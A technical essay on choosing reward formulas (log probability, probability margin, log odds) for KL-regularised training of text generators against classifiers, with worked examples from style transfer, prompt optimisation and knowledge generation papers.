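$$q^*(y) = \frac{\rho_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \rho_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logs gives $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{q^*(y)}{\rho_0(y)} + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this into the objective cancels $\rho_0$ and leaves

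$$J(q) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the generator. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when $q = q^*$, so $q^*$ is the unique optimum. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a similar proof for rewards with an upper limit. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to control theory in the 2000s and notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

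An ideally trained generator is therefore a reweighted copy of the starting model. For any two texts $a$ and $b$,

$$\frac{q^*(a)}{q^*(b)} = \frac{\rho_0(a)}{\rho_0(b)} \times e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that adding to the reward any quantity that depends only on the input leaves the optimum unchanged. With two labels, the probability margin $2p-1$ therefore has the same optimum as the probability $p$ with half the $\beta$.

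### The weight under each form

Suppose there are two labels and the classifier gives the target label probability $p$. Substituting each reward for $r$ in $e^{r/\beta}$ gives the weight that multiplies a text's starting probability. The last three columns compare the weights of two texts at $\beta = 1$.

| Reward | Weight | $p=0.5$ over $p=0.01$ | $p=0.999$ over $p=0.5$ | $p=0.999$ over $p=0.99$ |
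|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability | $p^{1/\beta}$ | 50 | 2.0 | 1.01 |
| Probability margin | $e^{(2p-1)/\beta}$ | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.02 |
| Log odds | $\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$ | 99 | 999 | 10.1 |

Log probability strongly penalises texts that miss the label, but adds almost no reward for greater classifier confidence in texts that already match it. Log odds keep increasing with confidence, because $p/(1-p)$ has no upper limit. The probability margin always lies between −1 and 1, so it can raise one text's probability relative to another's by at most a factor of $e^{2/\beta}$, which is about 7.4 at $\beta = 1$.

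That limit also protects bad texts. Here are three possible continuations of the film review, with invented probabilities and the optimum for each reward at $\beta = 1$:

| Continuation | $p$ | Starting model | Log probability | Probability margin | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "it gave me even less" | 0.01 | 60% | 1.6% | 20.1% | under 0.1% |
| "the first hour proved me wrong" | 0.90 | 39% | 95.6% | 77.5% | 26.0% |
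| "every perfect minute made my heart sing" | 0.999 | 1% | 2.7% | 2.4% | 74.0% |

With the probability margin as the reward, a fifth of the reviews are still negative. With log odds, the trained model usually writes a gushing sentence that the starting model would write once in a hundred attempts. Log probability removes the negative review and keeps the two positive ones in nearly their original proportions.

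A smaller $\beta$ soon makes the margin's limit irrelevant. At $\beta = 0.1$ the largest possible factor is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million.

With three or more labels, the logit margin over the strongest other label gives a text the weight $p_t / \max_{k \neq t} p_k$ at $\beta = 1$, so it favours texts for which every other label is much less probable than $t$. If the reward instead subtracts the mean of the other logits, the weight is $p_t$ divided by the geometric mean of the other probabilities, and a single nearly impossible label can make it very large.

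### Log probability and Bayes' rule

With log probability as the reward and $\beta = 1$, the optimum is

$$q^*(y) = \frac{\rho_0(y)\, p(\text{target} \mid y)}{\sum_{y'} \rho_0(y')\, p(\text{target} \mid y')}$$

By Bayes' rule, the result is the starting model's distribution conditioned on the target label. The denominator is the chance that a text from the starting model has that label. For the three continuations the denominator is 0.367, so the second one's probability is $0.39 \times 0.90 / 0.367 = 0.956$.

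Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derive this result using the example of inoffensive text. They treat the starting model as a prior belief about what to write and the reward as evidence that updates it. On this view, designing the reward means choosing a target distribution, and training is one of several ways to approximate it. Another way is to sample a text from the starting model and keep it with probability $p$, or else try again. The texts kept follow the conditioned distribution exactly, but the procedure is slow when the label is rare.

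In the derivation by Korbak and colleagues, $e^{r}$ has to be a probability, so the reward can't exceed zero. Log probability meets that condition, and so does the probability margin after subtracting 1. The subtraction does not change the optimum, but the corresponding sampler would keep 14% of the texts that the classifier is certain are negative. Log odds have no upper bound, so subtracting a constant can't make them meet the condition. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) calls $e^{r/\beta}$ a "pseudo-likelihood", a looser term that covers every form of the reward.

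The Bayesian result depends on how well calibrated the classifier is. If a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that readers would call the review positive, the optimum is the distribution of reviews that readers would call positive. If the classifier is overconfident, the optimum is also conditioned on the classifier's errors.

Other values of $\beta$ make the condition stricter or looser. At $\beta = 0.1$ the weight is $p^{10}$, the chance that ten independent readers would all call the text positive if each did so with probability $p$. This weight is 0.001 for $p = 0.5$, 0.35 for $p = 0.9$ and 0.99 for $p = 0.999$.

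### Extreme or merely adequate

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, argue that log probability is the right reward for a classifier trained on yes-or-no labels. They derive this from the goal of sampling texts that are "good" in some respect, using the formula for the optimum. They object to raw logits because a rise in the classifier's probability from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies a text's relative probability by 10. A person would hardly notice that difference, and a learned model probably can't measure it reliably.

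Log probability suits conditions that a text either meets or fails, such as a formal register or the absence of insults. Once a letter is clearly formal, making it stiffer does not improve it. Log odds suit a designer who wants the most unmistakable examples of a label, such as for a parody of a style. However, a two-label classifier's logit measures how certain the label is, not how intense the text is. A long review with ten mildly favourable remarks may score higher than one ecstatic sentence.

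When the wanted label is rare, weakening the penalty is a better remedy than using log odds, unless extreme texts are the aim. Suppose one text in a thousand from the starting model has $p = 0.99$ and all the others have $p = 0.01$. At $\beta = 1$, the wanted kind of text makes up 91% of the optimum's output under log odds, 9% under log probability and 0.7% under the probability margin. Halving $\beta$ raises the share under log probability to the same 91%, and log probability still favours $p = 0.999$ over $p = 0.99$ by less than 2%.

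Wang and colleagues take a middle course by subtracting a reference value $c$ from the log odds $m$ before taking the log probability, which gives the reward $\log \sigma(m - c)$. This reward rises almost one for one with the log odds well below $c$ and is nearly flat well above it, so the designer can choose how positive a text must be before the reward levels off. With $c = 3$, which corresponds to $p = 0.95$, a text with $p = 0.999$ outweighs one with $p = 0.5$ by a factor of about 21 at $\beta = 1$.

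They tested this reward on dialogue models, using reward models trained on human preferences. At every KL distance from the starting model, it beat the raw score according to two evaluators. It produced fewer very high and very low scores, and reduced two habits that the raw score had encouraged: answering in lists and telling people to consult a professional. The log transformation without a reference value made results worse. One likely cause is that a preference model's zero point is arbitrary. This does not apply to an ordinary classifier, whose log odds are zero at a probability of one half. The other is that a threshold set too low flattens the reward before the generator has improved much, which could also happen with a classifier. If most of the starting model's reviews already have $p$ above 0.9, plain log probability can rise only slightly.

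The choice also affects rewards that combine several labels. Suppose a review should be both positive and funny. The classifier's probabilities for these two labels are 0.9 and 0.9 for one draft, and 0.45 and 0.99 for another. Both drafts have the same sum of log odds, so near certainty about one label makes up for failing the other. With summed log probabilities at $\beta = 1$, the first draft's weight is 1.8 times the second's. Wang and colleagues show that the sum of log probabilities is the log probability that the text has both properties, if the two judgments are independent given the text.

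### Log odds in practice: book excerpts and film reviews

Researchers have rarely compared trained generators with an estimate of the optimum, but Ziegler and colleagues did so in their sentiment experiment, which used an Amazon-review classifier and book excerpts. For this comparison they used a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 that they had first fine-tuned on books. The experiment's models are far behind current ones, but the formula has not changed.

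They estimated the optimum for a given $\beta$ by sampling many continuations from the starting model and weighting each by $e^{r/\beta}$. Repeating this for different values of $\beta$ traced a curve of the highest average reward available at each KL divergence. After a run of the usual length, the generators earned average rewards well below this curve, though longer training closed most of the gap.

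At larger KL divergences, the trained generators received still higher rewards, but their text became less natural. Ziegler and colleagues could not estimate the optimum there. At a KL divergence of 10, a typical continuation is about $e^{10}$, or 22,000, times as probable as under the starting model, so an ordinary sample from the starting model would contain hardly any such texts. Log odds would be expected to keep rising in this way, whereas average log probability would have levelled off because it can't exceed zero.

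They then trained a larger GPT-2, with 774 million parameters, on human judgments. People made 5,000 comparisons, each time choosing the most "positive and happy" of four continuations. They trained a reward model on those choices and the generator on that model's scores. In the test, three people judged each of 1,024 excerpts by majority vote. The generator trained on human comparisons beat the untrained model in 88% of cases and the classifier-trained one in 77%.

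The 77% is weak evidence about margins, because the two generators differed in more than the reward formula. Besides the mismatch between product reviews and fiction, the people were told to consider the moods of the characters and the narrator, and to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative. The winning reward model's score had no upper limit either, so the lack of a ceiling can't by itself explain why the classifier-trained generator lost. Log odds may still have contributed by pushing that generator towards texts with extreme classifier scores. Testing this would require training a second generator on the same classifier's log probability and comparing the two at the same KL divergence.

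Rafailov and colleagues ran a similar experiment on the openings of film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. Even when PPO had direct access to that reward, it scored lower at a given KL divergence than their own method, which trains the generator on pairs of texts that the classifier has ranked. PPO had therefore not reached the optimum that the formula describes, and a real generator may fall well short of it.

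### What happens to diversity

Without a KL penalty, the optimal generator puts all its probability on the text with the highest reward, or on several texts if they tie. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

A very weak penalty has nearly the same effect. With two labels, log probability, the probability margin and log odds all rank texts in the same order, so as $\beta$ approaches zero, the generator converges on the text with the highest $p$ under all three, but at very different rates. At $\beta = 0.1$, a text with $p = 0.999$ outweighs one with $p = 0.99$ by a factor of 1.09 under log probability, 1.2 under the probability margin and about 11 billion under log odds.

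GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that a loss of diversity is often the correct solution to the stated objective, regardless of the training algorithm. Small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. At $\beta = 0.001$, a setting they mention, a difference of 0.01 in the probability margin multiplies one text's probability relative to the other's by 22,000.

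The sign of the margin, by contrast, gives the same reward to every text with the right top label. Dymetman proves that with such a two-valued reward, the optimum approaches the starting model conditioned on acceptance as $\beta$ goes to zero. Accepted texts keep their original relative probabilities. Raising the share of accepted texts from 10% to 90% multiplies their odds by 81, which requires $\beta \approx 0.46$ for a reward of 1 or −1. Raising it from 50% to 90% multiplies the odds by 9, which requires $\beta \approx 0.91$. The same $\beta$ can therefore leave many more rejected texts with one starting model than with another.

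Researchers disagree about whether to keep the original proportions. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) treat this as the ideal in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, since it preserves every correct answer the starting model could give. GX-Chen and colleagues object that good but rare texts stay rare, and they add reward to such texts until all good ones are about equally probable. For a sentiment classifier, keeping the original proportions seems safer, because the starting model's low probability for a garbled review is often all that keeps it out. Making all high-scoring reviews equally probable would remove that protection.

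A real generator can also end up less diverse than the optimal distribution. Dymetman shows this with three-token sequences that count as correct when the first and last tokens match. The generator could see only the previous token, so it could not represent the ideal distribution over the nine correct sequences. With a very weak penalty, it put 99.6% of its probability on one of them. Repeating a single accepted text is easier for a model to learn than spreading probability over all of them in the right proportions. Language models are far more flexible than this toy generator, so the example shows how diversity can be lost but does not predict how much they will lose.

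Kruszewski and colleagues address the problem by changing the measure of distance between generator and target. The usual objective mainly penalises a generator for writing texts that the target excludes, but theirs can also penalise it for neglecting texts that the target includes. On theorems in the proof language Lean, one setting of their method solved more problems within 256 attempts than any other method they tested. They checked proofs with an exact proof checker, which makes the target more trustworthy than one based on a learned classifier.

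Some loss of variety is just the removal of unwanted text. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) observes that entropy can fall as wrong answers disappear, even if the right answers stay as varied as before. It proposes a KL penalty that applies only to the distribution of correct answers, and reports better results on mathematics than with an ordinary penalty of similar strength. For film reviews, the corresponding measurement is the variety among positive reviews.

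*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that diversity keeps declining without the ordinary penalty, but that the penalty lowers training accuracy and can hold back a weak starting model. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes a second control, which raises the starting model's probabilities to a power before applying the reward weights. A power below 1 flattens the starting distribution, so a designer can widen the range of texts without changing how strongly the reward favours the label.

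## Two systems built on a margin: style transfer and prompt writing

Lai and colleagues used the margin to train generators that rewrite sentences in another register. Deng and colleagues used it to train a generator whose prompts help a frozen model label text. The language models in both systems are long obsolete, but the papers give enough detail to check what the reward contributed.

### Formality transfer

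Lai and colleagues used GYAFC, a corpus of paired informal and formal sentences from Yahoo Answers. It has 52,595 training pairs about entertainment and music and 51,967 about family and relationships, plus four human rewrites for every test sentence. The main generators were GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and BART, a 139-million-parameter model pretrained to repair corrupted text. Both learned to rewrite sentences in either direction.

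The reward classifier was a TextCNN, a small network that detects informative short runs of words. The reward was its probability margin for the target style, with a weight of 1, so a rewrite with a 0.9 probability of being formal earned 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Lai and colleagues added the policy gradient for this reward to the usual supervised loss on human rewrites. The supervised loss limits drift, so it takes the place of a KL penalty. GPT-2 generates the source sentence as well as the rewrite during training, so it was also rewarded for keeping the source in its original style, using the same margin with the two styles swapped.

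A second reward, with a weight of 0.2, covered content. It compares the BLEU score of a sampled rewrite with that of the greedy rewrite, which the generator produces by always taking its most probable token. Sancheti and colleagues, who devised this comparison for style transfer, subtract the sample's score from the greedy score and minimise the result as a loss. Lai and colleagues print the same subtraction but call it a reward. Maximising it would favour the worse samples, so this is probably a notation error. The results can't confirm whether training used the correct sign, because with all the training data the BLEU reward alone changed BLEU by at most 0.003. Its weight may have been too small to have much effect. A sample that beats the greedy rewrite by 0.10 in BLEU earns only 0.02, while the classifier's margin ranges from −1 to 1.

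The classifier reward had a clear effect. These are the results with all the training pairs and no BLEU reward:

| Generator and topic | Style accuracy without reward | With reward | BLEU without reward | With reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, entertainment | 82.1% | 91.7% | 0.549 | 0.543 |
| BART, entertainment | 78.4% | 84.1% | 0.578 | 0.571 |
| GPT-2, relationships | 85.0% | 91.6% | 0.576 | 0.569 |
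| BART, relationships | 80.1% | 87.4% | 0.600 | 0.601 |

Lai and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10% and 50% of the pairs, for twelve comparisons in all. The reward raised style accuracy in every one, by 5.6 to 11.4 percentage points, and never changed BLEU by more than 0.010. BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity in meaning, fell in all twelve, by 0.001 to 0.018. Each drop is tiny, but their consistency suggests that the reward slightly weakens content preservation.

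The reward was less reliable for an older recurrent network that Lai and colleagues trained from scratch. When they used all the training data, the reward lowered the network's style accuracy on entertainment from 80.4% to 78.9% but raised it on relationships from 78.9% to 82.4%.

One test sentence shows why a style classifier is not enough on its own. The writer picks the singer Omarion, who has the hair, clothes and body, "a triple deal on one person". BART changed the name to "Omar", and the recurrent network dropped the triple deal. A larger BART, with 406 million parameters, kept both. All three rewrites had a formality score of 1.000, so a margin from that classifier could not be used to rank them. The training signal for keeping the name has to come from the supervised loss or the content reward.

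### The classifier that measured the gain

Lai and colleagues also measured style accuracy with a TextCNN, which was either the reward classifier itself or a closely related one with the same architecture. According to the notes published with their code, the evaluation used the version with GPT-2's tokeniser, which implies that they had trained more than one. Neither the notes nor the paper specifies which version rewarded which generator.

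The accuracy figures partly measure how well the generator learned to write text that one kind of classifier assigns to the intended style. The evaluator assigned the intended style to 87.0% of the human rewrites about entertainment and 89.3% of those about relationships, compared with 91.7% and 91.6% for the rewarded GPT-2. GPT-2 may have written more plainly formal or informal sentences than people do, or it may have learned which phrases the TextCNN responds to. A classifier with a different architecture, or human judges, could have distinguished between these explanations.

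Lai and colleagues called human evaluation the natural next step. *Human Judgement as a Compass to Navigate Automatic Metrics for Formality Transfer* (2022) later reported human ratings for five systems and a set of human rewrites. A BART system ranked first for style (82.7 points, against 82.3 for the human rewrites) and fluency, and third for content. The ratings show that BART could produce convincing changes of register, but not what a classifier reward adds, because the comparison included only one BART system.

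### A five-token prompt for a frozen model

Deng and colleagues wanted a short prompt that would make a frozen language model, RoBERTa-large, classify text correctly. Their system appends a few generated tokens and a blank to the input, such as the review "I checked my watch four times before the interval". The model then assigns each label word a probability of filling the blank. The reward depends on the margin of the correct word, here "terrible", over the other label words.

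The generator is distilGPT-2, which has 82 million parameters and also stays frozen. Training changes only an added layer with 3.1 million weights. The generator's input is always the word "classification", not the review, so training produces one prompt for the whole task. A prompt's reward is averaged over all the training examples, with 16 per label, or 32 for a two-label task.

Deng and colleagues tested prompts of two and five tokens on seven tasks. Four of the tasks have two sentiment labels, two have five sentiment labels, and one has four news topics. Splitting the published accuracies by the number of labels gives these averages:

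| Method | Four two-label tasks | Three tasks with more labels | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompt | 81.6% | 51.3% | 68.6% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 77.5% | 58.9% | 69.5% |
| Labelled examples in the prompt | 85.4% | 54.5% | 72.2% |
| Trained prompt, 2 tokens | 89.6% | 54.2% | 74.4% |
| Trained prompt, 5 tokens | 91.1% | 55.5% | 75.8% |

The advantage over fine-tuning comes entirely from the two-label tasks. On four further datasets, with 2, 6, 10 and 14 labels, fine-tuning averaged 84.1% and the five-token prompts 68.0%. This is partly because fine-tuning benefits from extra data, and a task with 14 labels supplies 224 training examples, compared with 32 for a two-label task. *Hard Prompts Made Interpretable* also attributes the gap to the reward, a single number that does not identify the correct label as the gradient used in fine-tuning does, which matters more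 when there are many labels.

Deng and colleagues trained with soft Q-learning, so these results do not test the margin under a policy gradient. In soft Q-learning, a network estimates the eventual reward of each possible next token, and the generator picks tokens with probabilities that rise exponentially with those estimates. The objective also includes an entropy bonus to keep the generator trying alternatives. Deng and colleagues chose this method because it often did better than common policy gradients in their preliminary runs.

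### Why the prompts are gibberish

Many of the best prompts make no sense. For classifying news by topic, "imentariesariesaryary" reached 80% accuracy with RoBERTa-large. For another task in the same work, rewriting sentences in a different sentiment, the generator produced "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". Other prompts are ungrammatical but have a visible logic. Sentiment prompts often contain words such as "absolutely", "totally" and "downright", which make "great" or "terrible" a natural next word.

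The training objective explains part of this. An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a starting model that gives every token the same probability. That model doesn't favour readable text, so a meaningless prompt with a slightly higher margin scores higher than a sensible one.

*Hard Prompts Made Interpretable* identifies a second cause in the generator's design. In its experiments the vocabulary has 50,272 tokens, but the trainable layer outputs only 768 numbers, from which a fixed matrix computes an estimated reward for every token. These numbers are too few to fit all the estimates, so training fits the frequently chosen tokens best and leaves larger errors on the rest. Some improbable tokens get estimates that are far too high, and the generator keeps sampling them.

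To fix this, *Hard Prompts Made Interpretable* considers only the 10,000 tokens with the highest probability under the frozen language model at each position, and changes the entropy bonus so that most of those get a probability of exactly zero. The reward stays the same. Average accuracy on seven classification tasks was 82.8%, compared with 81.6% for Deng and colleagues' method with the same generator. For film reviews, the older method produced "o overall downright just downright". The newer one produced "This language delivery feels consistently", which is also not a sentence but is closer to English.

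Restricting the choice of tokens too far makes prompts more readable but hurts their performance. Deng and colleagues limited the generator to the 20 most probable tokens under GPT-2 at each step. On the sentiment-rewriting task, the prompts became far more fluent, but the score for preserving content fell from 72.1 to 52.4. Because the classification and rewriting experiments used different tasks, comparing them can't show exactly how much restriction it takes to hurt performance. Still, the classification results make it hard to argue that a good prompt has to be gibberish.

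### Does the piecewise reward deter one-class prompts?

Deng and colleagues worried that a generator rewarded with the probability of the correct label might find prompts that make the frozen model give the same answer to every input. They offered their piecewise reward as a remedy. For a margin $g$ on one example, its weights of 180 for negative margins and 200 for positive ones combine into one expression:

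$$R = 190\,g + 10\,|g|$$

The first term is the ordinary margin, scaled up. The second is a small bonus for the frozen model's confidence, whether its answer is right or wrong.

This bonus helps one-class prompts. Suppose a task has two labels with equally many examples, and the two label probabilities sum to 1. A prompt that always gives one class 0.99 has a margin of 0.98 on half the examples and −0.98 on the other half, so its average reward is $(196 - 176.4)/2 = 9.8$. A prompt that gives the correct class 0.52 on every input has a margin of 0.04 throughout and a reward of 8. The published formula therefore prefers the prompt that is right half the time to the one that is always right. The table adds a third prompt, which is right on 60% of the inputs:

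| Prompt | Accuracy | Average probability of correct label | Average margin | Average piecewise reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives one class 0.99 on every input | 50% | 0.50 | 0.00 | 9.8 |
| Gives the correct class 0.52 on every input | 100% | 0.52 | 0.04 | 8.0 |
| Gives the correct class 0.60 on 60% of inputs and 0.40 on the rest | 60% | 0.52 | 0.04 | 9.6 |

The plain probability and the plain margin both rank the one-class prompt last, so in this comparison the piecewise reward creates the problem it was meant to solve. Deng and colleagues later multiply all rewards by 5 and standardise them across a batch of prompts, but neither step changes the order. Swapping the two weights would change the order. With 200 for negative margins and 180 for positive ones, the one-class prompt averages −9.8 and the always-correct prompt 7.2.

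The flaw probably matters little in practice, because the bonus only affects the ranking of prompts whose rewards are otherwise close. A prompt that is right on 90% of the inputs, with margins of 0.6 when right and −0.6 when wrong, gets a reward of about 97. With four equally common labels, a prompt that always produces the same label gets about −84, because it is wrong three times out of four. The flaw is therefore limited to two-label tasks, and mainly to early training, when most prompts are barely better than chance.

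The formula has no jump at zero, but adding a jump would work. If each correct answer added 1 to the plain margin, the one-class prompt would score 0.50, the 60% prompt 0.64 and the always-correct prompt 1.04.

In the ablation by Deng and colleagues, the piecewise reward nevertheless led to strong prompts more consistently and to better average accuracy. They trained five-token prompts for film-review sentiment and news topics, using a smaller frozen model, distilRoBERTa-base. For each task, they ran both versions of the reward with five random seeds on a single set of training examples.

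The arithmetic undermines the explanation for that result, though not the result itself. On news topics, which have four labels, the plain margin already gives a one-class prompt a reward of about −0.49, so such prompts needed little further deterrence. The small bonus for confidence might help training in some other way, or the result might be luck, since it comes from only five seeds on one dataset.

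### Rewarding the change after each edit

*TEMPERA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) adapts the reward to a system that edits prompts instead of writing them from scratch. The system starts with a readable instruction and four labelled examples. A small network then makes at most eight edits for each input, such as deleting a phrase, swapping an example or replacing "positive" and "negative" with "great" and "terrible". PPO trains this network, while the text classifier, again RoBERTa-large, stays frozen.

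After each edit, the system computes a score from the probability $p$ of the correct label and the probability $q$ of the strongest other label:

$$s = 2.0 \log p - 1.8 \log q = 1.8\,(\log p - \log q) + 0.2 \log p$$

Written the second way, the score is mostly a logit margin, plus a small reward for giving the correct word a high probability. Zhang and colleagues' description of the score as positive for correct predictions and negative for wrong ones is only roughly true. If the correct word has a probability of 0.010 and its rival 0.007, the prediction is right but the score is about −0.28.

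The sign matters little here, because the reward for an edit is the change in score since the previous step. Suppose there are two labels and the initial prompt gives the correct one a probability of 0.6, for a score of 0.63. An edit that raises the probability to 0.9 lifts the score to 3.93 and receives a reward of 3.31. If the next edit lowers the probability to 0.8, the score drops to 2.45 and the reward is −1.48. The two rewards add up to 1.82, the difference between the final and initial scores. Apart from a slight discount on later rewards, the total therefore depends only on where the editing ends, but each edit still receives its own reward. With a single reward at the end, the network would have to learn which of eight edits had helped.

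This design also makes the reward measure how much the network increases the margin. If the frozen model already classifies an input confidently, the network can gain little reward by changing it and gets none for leaving it unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues report higher accuracy than the earlier prompt writer on four of five tasks. However, the figures they give for it are close to those Deng and colleagues published for two-token prompts. The five-token prompts did better:

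| Task | Prompt editor | Prompt writer, as listed by Zhang and colleagues | Five-token prompts, as published by Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 91.9% | 90.1% | 92.5% |
| Yelp reviews | 92.6% | 93.9% | 95.1% |
| Film reviews (MR) | 88.0% | 86.7% | 87.1% |
| Product reviews | 91.1% | 87.2% | 89.5% |
| News topics | 85.5% | 77.2% | 80.2% |

The editor outscores the five-token prompts on three of five tasks, and its average lead in this comparison shrinks from 2.8 percentage points to 0.9. It also draws its examples from a separate pool of 16 labelled texts, which the prompt writer does not have.

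Zhang and colleagues varied the editing tools, the number of examples and the size of the pool, but not the reward, so their results do not show whether rewarding changes in the margin works better than rewarding the final margin. Tailoring the prompt to each input raised accuracy on news topics from 81.3% to 84.3% and made almost no difference on SST-2.

### Prompt writers from 2024 to 2026

*Hard Prompts Made Interpretable* (2024) still used the margin, but later systems have moved away from it. In *PRL* (2025), the generator is a language model that writes several refined versions of a given base prompt at each training step. A frozen language model runs each version on a random sample of the training data. The reward depends on whether the frozen model's output is valid and whether it succeeds at the task, and GRPO updates the generator. Every stage of training produces new prompts, so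 the system ends with many candidates and selects from them. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026), which generates hints for image questions, also scores a hint by the final answers.

Current prompt optimisers differ from the systems of 2022 in several ways that make a margin less useful. The generator can write whole instructions in ordinary language, so it starts from sensible prompts and does not have to search for five tokens that happen to work. The frozen model often produces free text, and many commercial services return only that text, without the probabilities needed to compute a margin. When the model reasons before it answers, the probability of the final answer tends to be close to 1. Some optimisers, instead of training a generator, give a language model a list of the current prompt's failures, have it draft revisions, and keep the one that scores best.

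Dropping the margin also does less harm in prompt writing than it would in style transfer. A prompt for a whole task is tested on many inputs, so even right-or-wrong scores average out to a graded reward. With 32 examples, accuracy can take 33 values. In style transfer, one classifier labels each rewritten sentence, and without the margin or the probability, the reward for that sentence can take only two values.

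The margin still adds information when the sample is small. Two prompts that each classify 28 of 32 reviews correctly have the same accuracy, but the average margin can favour the one that is right by wider margins and wrong by narrower ones. Measuring the margin this way requires a frozen model that exposes its label probabilities and answers without reasoning first, as RoBERTa-large did.

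## Experiments that change only the form of the reward

The style-transfer and prompt-writing systems show that a margin can train a generator, but not whether another function of the same scores would have done better. Testing that requires changing only the formula while keeping the generator, the scoring model and the training data fixed, which few experimenters have done. The closest comparisons come from a 2022 system that writes facts for a frozen question-answering model and a 2026 system that trains a small model to pass for a larger one.

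### Facts for a frozen question-answering model

Liu and colleagues trained T5-large, a language model with 770 million parameters, to write background knowledge for a frozen model, UnifiedQA-large, which answered the questions. They first trained T5-large to imitate facts written by the much larger GPT-3. They then trained it with PPO for a million episodes on eight datasets, with a KL penalty for drifting from the imitation-trained model. These models are far behind current ones, but the comparison is still useful because some questions have up to eight possible answers, so the choice of rival answer matters.

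One riddle asks what "causes bad breath and frightens blood-suckers", and offers tuna, iron, trash, garlic and pubs. The trained generator wrote "Garlic is a strong-smelling food", which changed the frozen model's answer from wrong to right. Suppose the scores were as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Answer | Score without the fact | Score with the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Garlic | −1.4 | −0.6 |
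| Tuna | −1.1 | −1.5 |
| Each of the other three | −3.0 | −3.0 |

The margin of the correct answer rises from −0.3 to 0.9. The reward is half the difference between the tanh values of the two margins, or $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.716 + 0.291) = 0.50$. A fact that left the margin unchanged would get a reward of zero, even if the frozen model's answer was right.

The scores are average log probabilities per token. The printed formula has a stray minus sign, which would give the least likely answer the highest score. Liu and colleagues treat the highest-scoring answer as the model's prediction, so they must have meant to leave the sign out.

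They trained a separate generator with each of five rewards. The second column below gives each reward's value for the garlic fact. "Seen" is the average accuracy on five of the training datasets, and "unseen" is the average on four datasets not used in training.

| Reward | Garlic fact | Seen | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in tanh of the margin, halved | 0.50 | 60.36% | 41.53% |
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.60 | 59.11% | 40.61% |
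| Change in that probability | 0.26 | 60.69% | 40.91% |
| Change in the correct answer's raw score | 0.80 | 58.26% | 39.86% |
| Change in the sign of the margin, halved | 1.00 | 58.32% | 41.16% |
| Imitation stage only | – | 57.00% | 40.70% |
| No fact | – | 55.07% | 39.59% |

### A built-in test of how much the gaps mean

Two of these rewards, the probability with the fact and the change in probability, should favour exactly the same facts. The change subtracts the probability without the fact, a baseline that does not depend on the generated text.

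Yet the two generators differ by 1.58 points on the seen datasets, more than either differs from the one trained with the tanh reward.

The gap may be due to chance, but it could also come from how the rewards were scaled. Before PPO began, Liu and colleagues rescaled each reward by its mean and standard deviation across the training questions. The plain probability varies a lot between easy and hard questions, so its standard deviation is probably larger than that of the change in probability, and dividing by it would weaken the reward more relative to the KL penalty. The baseline may also have made the updates less noisy, although PPO's value network already removes much of that noise. None of these explanations depends on which facts the reward favours, so a gap of this size isn't evidence that one formula favours better facts than another.

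The "without the fact" terms in the other rewards are also baselines, so the experiment compares four functions of the frozen model's scores: the tanh of the margin, the probability, the raw score and the sign.

The raw score came last in both columns, and on the unseen datasets it did worse than the imitation stage alone. A plausible reason is that the raw score has no term for rival answers, so a fact that makes garlic and tuna more likely by the same amount earns a reward without bringing the frozen model any closer to the right answer.

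The sign reward scored about two points lower than tanh on the seen datasets but only 0.37 lower on the unseen ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that their tanh reward generalises better than the change in probability, but its 0.62-point lead on unseen data is weak evidence for this. On NumerSense, one of the four unseen datasets, the validation scores move in half-point steps, which suggests about 200 questions. Each additional correct answer there would raise the four-dataset average by 0.125 points, so five would account for the whole lead.

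Liu and colleagues report a single figure for each reward, with no repeated runs or error bars. They chose each run's best checkpoint by its accuracy on validation questions, and the seen column also reports validation accuracy, which tends to inflate the results. On the test questions of the same five datasets, the tanh generator raised accuracy by 4.35 points over using no fact, compared with 5.29 points on the validation questions. The seen average also leaves out three training datasets on which the facts slightly lowered accuracy, all of which UnifiedQA had already been trained on.

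### Do the facts help anyone else?

A generator trained against one frozen model might learn phrases that influence only that model. Liu and colleagues tested this by giving the generated facts to UnifiedQA models of three other sizes and to a different question-answering model, Unicorn. Accuracy rose for all of them, including one four times the size of the generator. This is good evidence that the facts contain some general information, though most of the models belong to one family. Liu and colleagues ran this test only on the tanh generator, so the result doesn't show whether another reward would have produced facts that transfer less well.

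Three experts in language processing also rated the facts that the frozen model had relied on, without knowing whether each one had corrected the model's answer or made a right answer wrong. They judged 64% of the facts true, 25% false and the rest undecidable, and considered 58% helpful and 24% harmful. Of the rated facts, 420 had corrected an answer and 246 had made a right answer wrong. The experts found 84% of the correcting facts helpful and 62% of the misleading ones harmful, so the facts' effects on the frozen model's answers roughly matched human judgment.

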